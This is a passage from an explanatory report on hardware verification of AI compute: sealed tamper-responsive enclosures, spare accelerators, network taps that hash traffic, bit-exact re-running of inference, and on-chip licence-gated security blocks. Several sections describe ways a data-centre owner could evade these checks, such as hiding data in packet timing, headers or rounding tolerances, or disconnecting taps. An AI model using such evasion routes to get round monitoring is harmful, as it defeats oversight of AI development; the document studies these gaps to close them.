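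The 5% is only an example. The best-known historical figures come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the job 419 times, a rate of 17 a year per 100 accelerators. GPU problems, including faulty HBM, caused nearly 59% of these interruptions, or about 10 a year per 100 accelerators.

More recent clusters may fail more often. Salpekar and colleagues estimate about 29,000 failures a year for 100,000 GPUs at Meta, or 29 per 100 GPUs. If GPUs cause the same share of failures as in the Llama 3 run, about 17 of those 29 would be GPU failures, and about 16% of GPUs would fail at least once a year.

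| Accelerators in the enclosure | Opened within a year at 5% | At 10% (Llama 3) | At 16% (recent estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 4 | 19% | 34% | 50% |
| 8 | 34% | 57% | 75% |
| 72 | 98% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The two right-hand columns probably overstate the need for repairs, because a restart can clear many GPU faults. An enclosure designer needs to know how many faults only a technician can fix, and a count of interruptions doesn't show that. On the other hand, the table leaves out cables, switches, pumps and power supplies, which also break and may be inside the enclosure.

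### Spares in a sealed rack

A rack can stay sealed for years if it contains enough spare accelerators. Petrie and Aarne compare this to solid-state drives, which have spare memory regions to replace those that wear out.

With a 5% annual failure rate, an accelerator has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% chance of failing within three years, so a rack of 72 would lose 10.3 on average. Ten spares would not be enough in 45% of racks. For a 95% chance of lasting three years, the rack needs 15 spares, which leaves 57 accelerators for work and ties up 21% of the rack's throughput. With Meta's failure rates the result is much worse:

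| Annual failure rate | Expected failures in three years | Spares needed | Throughput tied up | Average loss without reserved spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (example) | 10.3 | 15 | 21% | 7% |
| 10% (Llama 3) | 19.5 | 26 | 36% | 14% |
| 16% (recent estimate) | 29.3 | 36 | 50% | 22% |

The last column applies if the software uses every working accelerator and continues with fewer as they fail. This loses much less because the rack starts with all 72 in use. But large jobs usually divide a model among groups of equal size. If each group needs eight accelerators, a rack with 63 working ones can use only 56.

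Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 5% cost increase if regulation required it. In a rack of 72 accelerators, that allows three reserved spares, which would be enough only if no more than about 0.6% of accelerators failed permanently each year. The 20% limit, for cases with high-level support, allows twelve spares and an annual failure rate of up to 3.8%. A rack that nobody can open is therefore practical only if permanent failures are far rarer than the interruptions in Meta's clusters.

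### Why grids make spares harder

Spares work best when any accelerator can replace any other. In Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks, each accelerator connects to central switches, which can send a failed accelerator's traffic to a spare anywhere in the rack. A switch failure affects every accelerator, but a few spare switches are cheaper than dozens of spare accelerators.

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are connected in a grid, with each accelerator wired to its neighbours. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single failed device can cause non-trivial routing problems. If an accelerator in the middle fails, a spare at the edge has no direct connection to its neighbours, so messages have to take a detour, which adds delay and puts more traffic on the remaining links.

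When an accelerator in a sealed grid fails, the simplest remedy is to stop using its whole row. In an 8 by 8 grid, one failure removes 8 of 64 accelerators, or 12.5% of the throughput, and a second failure in another row doubles the loss. A switched rack of 72 accelerators loses only 1.4% per failure. For grids, sealing each accelerator or board separately makes more sense, so that a technician can replace it.

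### Opening an enclosure under supervision

Instead of including spares, the parties could let technicians open the enclosure while inspectors watch. A safe procedure might have five steps:

1. The owner moves the rack's work to other hardware.
2. The rack erases its keys and the model's weights, so that nothing secret remains inside.
3. The owner and the inspectors both sign an order that suspends the tamper response.
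4. A technician replaces the faulty part while an inspector checks that nothing else changes.
5. After closing the enclosure, they record a new reference for the sensors and install new keys.

Suppose each opening takes the enclosure out of service for a day. With inspectors on site and a 5% failure rate, a rack opened after every failure would lose 1% of its throughput. A tray of four accelerators would lose less than 0.1%. If inspectors came every three months instead, a rack would lose 1.1% to the four openings and another 0.6% to broken accelerators waiting for the next visit. Even at a failure rate of 16%, the total loss would be 3.3%, compared with 50% for a rack that relies on reserved spares.

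Supervised repair could make the rack the fastest choice for training. In the tests on eight Blackwell chips, Nvidia's confidential mode reduced training throughput by 12 to 21%, mainly because of communication between the chips. A rack enclosure that made NVLink encryption unnecessary and lost 1 to 3% to repairs would be much better. The advantage nearly disappears for inference, since well-tuned software lost only about 3% of throughput with long answers. Smaller enclosures with encrypted links are therefore preferable for inference, because a breach exposes fewer accelerators.

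A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 1,389 racks, so if each rack is opened four times a year, inspectors would have to attend about 15 openings a day. Each opening gives the owner's technicians a chance to add or change something, which the inspector would have to notice among thousands of parts. Attackers could also forge the order that suspends the tamper response, which would let them open the rack without triggering it. Petrie and Aarne would prefer enclosures that nobody can reopen once they are closed.

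With small enclosures, a technician can remove a faulty tray without opening it, insert a sealed replacement and send the old one to a supervised repair centre. If repairs take a month and 5% of accelerators fail each year, about 430 of a cluster's 25,000 trays will be away at any time. The owner needs 1.7% more trays as spares, or only 0.4% more accelerators if each has its own enclosure. If nobody may ever open a tray, the owner has to either scrap three good accelerators with each faulty one or run the tray with the remaining three.

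An owner who expels the inspectors also loses access to authorised repairs. At a 5% annual failure rate, about 14% of the accelerators in the sealed racks would fail over the next three years. These losses put some pressure on the owner, but they accumulate far too slowly to replace a tamper response.

### Products with the highest certification

Commercial tamper-responsive enclosures already exist, but for much smaller computers. FIPS 140-2, the second version of the US government's standard for cryptographic devices, has four levels. Level 1 has almost no physical requirements, and Level 2 requires tamper evidence. At Level 3, the device must erase its unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover or door. At Level 4, the enclosure must be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and the device must then erase its keys immediately. It must also protect them at abnormal temperatures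 and voltages.

The standard is about protecting secrets, so a device can reach Level 4 without being able to prevent later use of its processor. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices on sale had a Level 4 rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Both companies publish little about their physical defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the devices would resist an attack by a state.

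IBM sells the 4770, its latest cryptographic coprocessor, for its z16 and z17 mainframes. According to IBM's data sheet, it is a half-height, half-length expansion card, about 17 by 7 cm, that uses at most 23.44 watts. A 1,200-watt accelerator produces 51 times as much heat. If the card detects tampering, it destroys its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable, which is more than Level 4 requires.

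The 4770 has to stay within set environmental limits from the day it leaves the factory. In operation, the surrounding air must be between 5 and 40 °C and flow over the module at 1.5 metres a second or more. In storage, the temperature must not fall below 1 °C. Outside these limits, the tamper sensors may permanently disable the card. Nvidia's newest servers accept coolant at up to 45 °C, so an accelerator enclosure would need sensors with a higher limit.

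IBM compensates for the lack of repairs with redundancy. The card has two pairs of processors that run in lockstep, and it compares their results in every clock cycle. This is practical for a 23-watt card, but running every calculation twice on an accelerator would halve its throughput.

Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 is closer to what an AI server needs because it encloses a complete small server board. The company's *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy* (2021) describes an inner metal box surrounded by a tamper-sensitive membrane, with an outer metal box around both. A secure microcontroller constantly sends a random signal through the membrane and checks that it comes back correctly. If the membrane breaks, the microcontroller erases the device's keys.

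The board can have up to 16 processor cores and four memory modules. Boards like this typically use tens of watts, sometimes about 100. All of the board's connections run through two ribbon cables, whereas an accelerator tray needs coolant pipes, thick power cables and terabytes per second of bandwidth.

Switching on the server board permanently invalidates the R1's certificate, so the Level 4 rating applies to the enclosure and its microcontroller, not to a working server. HashiCorp's *Private Machines*, a page about one of its software partners, describes a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first Level 4 certified "cloud-ready server". The R1's certificate is good evidence that someone can build a sealed box large enough for a server board, but not that the box works with a computer running hot under load inside it.

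Neither company's product allows repairs. The R1 has no maintenance role, so no user is authorised to open it for servicing. Private Machines will not reinitialise a module after tampering, and anyone who connects to the module can tell from the missing manufacturer-signed certificates that it is no longer in its original state. Supervised resealing would therefore need a new design, and probably a new kind of certification.

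Both certificates have also expired, the ENFORCER R1's on 23 May 2026 (sec-certs, *ENFORCER R1*) and the IBM 4770's on 21 September 2026 (NIST, *Certificate #4558*, 2023). They expired because of the move to a newer version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, which doesn't mean that anyone has broken the devices. A successor, the ENFORCER R2, was awaiting review under FIPS 140-3 in September 2025 (sec-certs, *ENFORCER R2*).

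### Enclosures for AI servers

At least two start-ups are working on protection for AI servers. One of them, TamperSec, says in a recruitment notice that it develops secure enclosures for AI hardware that prevent "nanometer modifications" to chips, but no test results support the claim. The notice also mentions sensor layers, networks of conductive tracks, and tests under heat and electromagnetic interference, which suggests a security mesh combined with shielding.

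*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a post on a forecasting blog, says TamperSec's components can be added to existing high-performance servers. It quotes a second company, Earendil, as working on "instant, irreversible hardware destruction upon tampering attempts" with "military-grade components". If both claims are true, the two approaches could complement each other, since one detects an intrusion and the other prevents later use of the hardware. But an operator would need to know the false-alarm rate before installing a destructive device, and neither company seems to have published one.

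Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne's proposed combination of guarantee processor and enclosure, has been slow. According to the blog post, projects received about $4 million from two philanthropic funders in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. By early 2026 there were no active projects because of high development costs and weak commercial incentives, according to the post. Two $3 million racks would cost more than those grants provided, so it is not surprising that nobody has tested a sealed rack.

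### What the SL5 draft requires

Demand could come from AI developers who want to protect their own models. In March 2026, a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists published the SL5 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues. The standard is meant to enable leading developers to reach Security Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer at that level could plausibly withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

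The draft requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the accelerator's memory, so an enclosure around a small security chip would not be enough. If HBM is unencrypted, the smallest enclosure that meets the requirement surrounds the whole package. Under the draft, each organisation chooses sensors and responses based on its own risk assessment.

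Existing hardware may require a larger enclosure. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on a protected environment in the host processor. An attacker who tampers with that processor might undermine the accelerator without touching it, so the enclosure should include both, which usually means a tray or server. They want future accelerators to control their own memory isolation, which would allow the enclosure to shrink to the package again.

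The draft also removes the main speed advantage of a large enclosure, which is that chips inside it can exchange data unencrypted. It requires accelerators in a weight enclave, the isolated part of the network that holds the most sensitive models, to encrypt all traffic between chips, even inside a guarded building, so that an intruder who gets through the outer wall still can't read the data on the cables. Smaller enclosures become more attractive because a developer who follows the draft has the encryption overhead at any enclosure size.

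The draft adds protection around the accelerators at the rack and hall levels. Systems that process the protected models need shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The racks stand in halls with continuous walls, intrusion sensors and double-door entrances. At least two authorised people must be present in these halls at all times, and guards may have as little as five minutes to respond to an alarm.

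Such a hall protects an owner who wants protection, but it offers much less to a treaty partner because the guards work for the owner. Inspectors could watch the doors, but 7,200 accelerators with a 5% annual failure rate would have about one failure a day, so technicians would frequently go in and out. For verification, a hall is best used as an outer layer that makes it hard to bring in specialised equipment unnoticed.

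A larger enclosure also helps protect a chip-sized one inside it. Petrie and Aarne point out that tampering inside the chip-sized enclosure would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam. The larger enclosure makes that equipment harder to get into place.

### Built in or added later

Manufacturers can build the protection into new accelerators or retrofit it to existing ones, and others can also do the retrofitting. Integration gives the best security because the protection is in place before the chip leaves the factory, and a guarantee processor on the same silicon is hard to disconnect. With a retrofit, someone could alter an accelerator before the enclosure goes on, or divert it so that it never gets one. The supply chain between the chip factory and the sealing site therefore needs its own checks.

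Integration is slow. As a rough estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add the changes to all leading accelerator designs. They then use an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, which suggests that an older generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. Together this gives

1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years to 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years

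from the day the manufacturer starts working on it. If manufacturers began in December 2026, protected chips would displace unprotected ones in frontier development between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

The estimate depends on the stock of chips continuing to grow rapidly. If growth slowed, older accelerators would make up a larger share of the total for longer. They would also remain useful for inference and smaller training runs after they stopped being competitive at the frontier, so an agreement covering these uses would have to wait longer or include the old chips in some other way. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to request security features while a chip is still being designed.

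Retrofits could arrive sooner. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate of two to four years for retrofitted components if integration goes smoothly. The paper's own estimates, counted from early 2026, are three to eight years to develop and widely deploy retrofitted tamper-evident hardware, and six to twelve years for hardware that could withstand attacks by states. The paper's own figures are estimates of what is feasible with substantial funding and help from chipmakers, not predictions of what will happen.

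Larger enclosures are usually faster to develop because they depend less on the details of one accelerator, whereas a package enclosure needs a new design for every chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest matching standard dimensions, such as those of the open MGX rack design used in Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks. A designer could then keep the same outer wall for several chip generations, as long as its pipes and power connections could handle the extra heat.

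Petrie and Aarne wanted their system to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. That date now looks unachievable for tamper-responsive hardware, because there is no publicly known full-size prototype of a sealed accelerator rack. An agreement in the next few years would have to begin with seals and cameras on existing racks. Retrofitted enclosures could follow, around either trays or racks depending on whether the owner admits inspectors for repairs, and later chips could include package-level protection.

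## Designs that do not seal the accelerator

Nobody has yet demonstrated a sealed enclosure around a full-size AI server, so some researchers propose leaving the accelerator unsealed and putting the protection elsewhere. One approach checks the accelerator's work from outside, using small devices on the network cables. Another builds thousands of tiny locks into the chip.

### Fingerprints of the traffic

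Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a way for rival states to check each other's AI data centres without modifying the accelerators. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its main component is the network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. Taps sit on every link between a group of servers and the outside world. They compute a hash of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the data changes. The check has six steps:

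1. A user's request enters through a tapped link, and the answer leaves through it.
2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends the hashes to the verifier, the party that checks the owner's claims. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy, so the owner can confirm that the tap sends nothing else.
3. The owner stores the original data, with a list of which hashes belong to which job.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
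5. The owner feeds the matching data into an isolated group of computers in its own building.
6. These computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the work with the declared model and compare the results. They also check whether the work broke any rules, then release a short verdict.

The isolated group contains at least three separate systems: one the owner trusts, one the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Nothing leaves the group until their verdicts agree, so neither the owner nor the verifier has to trust the other's chips.

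Re-running a large model takes fast accelerators, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. A small trusted device therefore gives an ordinary accelerator the inputs but withholds the result the owner claimed. Even a compromised accelerator then has to do the calculation to produce a matching result.

### Guards and inspections

In this design, guards, cameras and sensors watch the building, the tap cables and everyone who enters. They also monitor the servers for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors examine random samples of the optical parts, which are simple enough to check under a microscope. Each side still distrusts any chip it did not make, even after inspection.

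The isolated computers need the strictest protection, because they handle unencrypted model weights and some belong to the verifier. Cankaya thinks they could fit in three racks, a tiny part of a large data centre.

An owner might try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes blocking this with simple enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections, and estimates that the parts would cost at most 1% as much as the cluster. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. At 1,000 bits per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, but sending out a 1,000-word answer would take less than a minute.

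### What a tap costs

Taps are cheapest at the edge of the data centre, where traffic is relatively light. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that 256 H100-class GPUs serving a language model produce 385,000 tokens a second. With each token sent in a package of about 250 bytes, the traffic is 0.77 gigabits per second, or about 600 gigabits per second for a data centre with 200,000 GPUs. Even if the real traffic were 100 times greater, the equipment would cost about $885,000, or 0.01% of the cost of a $9.3 billion data centre.

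| Location of the taps | What they capture | Estimated share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | requests, answers, commands | about 0.01% |
| Storage network | models and data that the servers load or save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Optical links between accelerators | random samples of intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links inside a rack | traffic within the rack | no estimate |

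A passive tap splits off some of the light in an optical fibre and lets the rest continue, so it adds almost no delay. Engineers still have to show that enough light remains on the fastest links. Copper links need an active device that receives and resends the signal, adding at least about 60 nanoseconds of delay. A small exchange between eight Blackwell chips normally takes 3.7 microseconds, so two 60-nanosecond devices in its path would make it about 3% longer. The chip or cable maker would have to help, because standard parts do not give outsiders access to the data.

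Taps at the edge deliberately add a longer delay, because an owner could otherwise hide messages in the timing of packets. An owner could also hide messages in unused parts of the packet headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that overwrites these header fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule, for example every 10 milliseconds. Users wait slightly longer for their answers, but the accelerators can keep working.

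### What re-running the work costs

Re-running 1% of the work takes about 1% of the computing power, if the second run is as efficient as the first. The owner also has to store the traffic, which at 600 gigabits per second comes to 6.5 petabytes a day. If storage costs $20 per terabyte, keeping a year's traffic would cost about $47 million, or 0.5% of the price of the data centre. Compression should reduce this considerably, since most of each package is the same repeated text.

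A much smaller sample is enough to detect widespread cheating. In Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), re-running 3,200 sequences a day gives a 96% chance of exposing an owner who misreports 0.1% of its work. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, this takes about 0.001% of the computation used to serve the daily traffic of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Re-running ten times as many sequences, each about 17 times as long, takes 0.16%.

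Re-running 1% of all requests is useful when even a few hundred violations matter. As with sampled traffic, this would probably catch at least one of 300 forbidden requests, but if there were only one, it would probably be missed. A sample of 3,200 requests out of billions would almost certainly miss all 300.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing the data, may eventually replace the isolated computers. In a test that Cankaya cites, proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one GPU, thousands of times longer than the pass itself. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs out of 200,000 could still prove enough requests each day to rule out violations above 0.028%, with 95% confidence. But these proofs do not reproduce the rounding of a real accelerator, so they cannot yet confirm an exact match.

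### How exactly AI work can be repeated

Computers round numbers after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). An accelerator splits long sums into parts, and the split depends on the software and on the batch size, the number of requests it handles together. The rounding differences occasionally change a token, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely token.

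Most of this variation has causes that the owner can record. Cankaya ran widely used inference software without modification and got identical results, down to the last bit, whenever the following stayed the same:

- the type of accelerator
- the software versions
- the model and its number format
- the way the model was split between chips
- the batch size

Different cards of the same type also matched. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where parallel parts of the program added to the same number in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the owner would have to log one extra number per step.

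The verifier may not need the same accelerator. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of Nvidia chips. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the program correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type.

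*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that convert text into numbers for search. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size or processor type changed them. With one 8-bit format, results changed by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch, compared with about 0.0001 for 16-bit numbers on a GPU. The owner would have to record the whole batch, not just its size, for such formats.

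Another option is software that gives the same result at any batch size. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one version, which is more than Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept even with high-level support. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version, which it uses in its V4 model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service that also produces repeatable results, so anyone can check a job by re-running it. An operator whose results don't match loses a deposit.

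All of these results are for inference. Training uses additional operations that can add numbers in an unpredictable order, though DeepSeek has replaced them with repeatable versions. To re-run a training step, a verifier would also need a copy of the model saved just before that step.

### When an exact match is impossible

Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test for cases where the verifier's setup differs from the owner's. Both sides use the same random seed. For each possible next token *i*, the verifier calculates a score

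zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the model's preference for the token, T is the temperature (a setting for how much randomness to allow) and gᵢ is a random number from the shared seed. The token with the highest score should be the one that the owner reported. If it isn't, the verifier measures how far the reported token's score falls below the highest. Rounding usually causes small gaps, while the wrong model or settings cause larger or more frequent ones.

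More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the test almost always detected a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. It was less effective on Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model, when the honest results came from a mix of A100 and H200 GPUs. In that case, the standard version could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The statistical test also takes less computing power, because a model can read a finished answer three to five times faster than it can write one. Checking 1% of the work this way would take 0.2 to 0.3% of the computing power. But reading and writing round numbers differently, so the verifier can't require the results to match exactly.

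An owner could use the tolerated differences to smuggle out data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could remain hidden. In a fully used cluster of 200,000 GPUs, that would be 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Requiring exact matches would prevent this.

### Mismatches as false alarms

Karvonen and colleagues set their tests to wrongly flag 1% of honest batches. A verifier who checked 3,200 batches a day would get about 32 false alarms. Exact matching should produce far fewer, but a memory error or an incorrect log entry can still cause one.

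False alarms also make cheating harder to detect. If 0.1% of honest work failed the check, the verifier would need about 16,000 samples instead of 3,000 to detect cheating in another 0.1% with roughly 95% confidence. Cankaya recommends measuring typical errors before deployment and agreeing in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but does not specify the procedure.

A mismatch costs much less throughput than a false tamper alarm because the accelerators keep running during the investigation.

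### From drawings to a pilot

In mid-2026 *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, described a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s that combines taps with Karvonen and colleagues' test. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including failures.

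Much of the engineering remains to be done. According to *Fides*, an open-source software version of a tap, Amodo has rated six of the 17 necessary lines of work as not started and seven as not on track. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. That seems possible for inference at the edge of a data centre but optimistic for training.

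### Thousands of locks on one chip

Taps can show what an owner did, but they cannot stop the accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as adding certain numbers or routing data left or right.

A block has a counter that starts at zero when the chip is switched on. Each operation lowers the counter by one, and the block stops working when none are left. Refilling it takes four steps:

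1. The block generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The chip sends the number to an authoriser, such as a regulator or the parties to a treaty.
3. The authoriser signs the number with its private key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, then raises the counter.

An old licence cannot be reused because the random number has changed. The authoriser switches off a chip by not issuing any more licences, so the method works even on a smuggled chip with no internet connection. Unlike attestation, the main design stores no secret on the chip, and reading the public key from a security block does not help an attacker forge a licence.

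### Why many blocks are harder to remove than one

An attacker who wants to use the chip without a licence has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of bypassing *n* blocks is *q*ⁿ. With a 99.9% success rate and 5,000 blocks, this is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

Time is another obstacle. At one minute per block, one machine would need three and a half days for a single chip and 95 years for 10,000 chips. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use on a scale of about 10,000 chips. He mainly considers an attack by a secret non-state project with $1 billion. Resisting a state is a more ambitious goal.

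The calculation assumes that the attacker has to defeat each block separately. A design flaw shared by all the blocks, or a stolen signing key, could unlock the whole chip at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several types of block, including some that use no cryptography, and requiring several parties to approve each licence. Reviewers would also have to check the chip's layout for computations that bypass the blocks.

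### Area, power and delay

Petrie estimates that one block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or up to 40,000 transistors. On an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks would take up

10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip. He gives no figures for power or speed. If the blocks used as much power per transistor as the rest of a 1,200-watt accelerator, they would need 6 watts. The real figure is probably lower because the signature circuits, which make up most of each block, run only when a licence arrives.

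The blocks need not slow the chip if designers put them on signal paths that can absorb the added delay. A block that added 1% to the delay of the slowest path would reduce the clock speed of the circuits on that clock by about 1%. Chip designers could calculate the slowdown before manufacturing, but there seem to be no published results.

Licences could cause more downtime than the circuits do. Petrie suggests making them last for days, so that a network failure does not stop the chips. But every counter returns to zero when the power goes off, so after a blackout a cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need a billion new licences. An authoriser that signed a million a second would take about 17 minutes to issue them, and training could not resume during that time.

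The random numbers also have to leave the data centre, which may worry owners who keep their systems offline. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of data per chip, but 10,000 blocks sending 16 bytes each would total 160 kilobytes.

Only the chip's designer can add security blocks, and only to a new generation of chips, so Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in protections applies to them too. Taps at the edge need the data-centre owner's cooperation, but not the chipmaker's.

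### How they compare with a sealed enclosure

| | Tamper-responsive enclosure | Taps and re-running | Security blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects that someone has opened the chip | yes | no | no |
| Protects weights from physical access | yes, if it responds in time | no | no |
| Shows what the chip computed | only with a guarantee processor | yes, for a sample | no |
| Prevents use after the owner leaves an agreement | if it disables the chip | no | yes, once licences run out |
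| Can protect existing chips | possibly | yes | no |

Taps keep the owner's model secret from the verifier, but they do not protect it from a thief or a disloyal technician who can reach the accelerator. Cankaya requires only that the new equipment leave the data centre no less secure than before. This is reasonable for a treaty, where the owner already has the model, but it does not help a developer who wants to keep its weights from a foreign state.

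Taps can also miss work that stays inside the monitored group. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole training run could stay within one pod and never cross a tap between pods. Cankaya and colleagues reply that the results are of little use until they leave the building, and that the edge taps would record them leaving. This argument is strong if the owner wants to smuggle out a whole model, but weaker if the owner only wants short answers from a secret model.

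Cankaya also proposes testing the accelerators' memory. The verifier fills it with random data, which overwrites any hidden model, and then requests random pieces of that data under a time limit. Local memory responds within about 0.2 microseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. Wiping a whole pod's memory would take tens of minutes, so spending half an hour on it each month would reduce throughput by about 0.07%. But nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can reliably distinguish local memory from remote memory, and hidden data could survive on storage drives, which take hours to wipe.

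Neither taps nor memory tests stop an owner who disconnects them. Cankaya designed the system for states that want to hide their cheating, and the verifier would notice at once that the hashes had stopped. Security blocks would still halt the chips, but only after the chips used up their remaining allowance. The allowance is counted in operations rather than time, so an owner could save it for the most important work.

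Security blocks do not react when someone opens the package, and they leave the weights in HBM readable. They also give the authoriser power over legitimate work, and if all the signing keys were lost, the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backup copies of the keys in several places. He also suggests that later versions could permit only approved models and keep a signed record of what the chip has done. He lists secure enclosures as an additional defence against physical attacks. An enclosure that only had to delay an attacker, not protect a secret key, could be much simpler than one that has to detect every intrusion.
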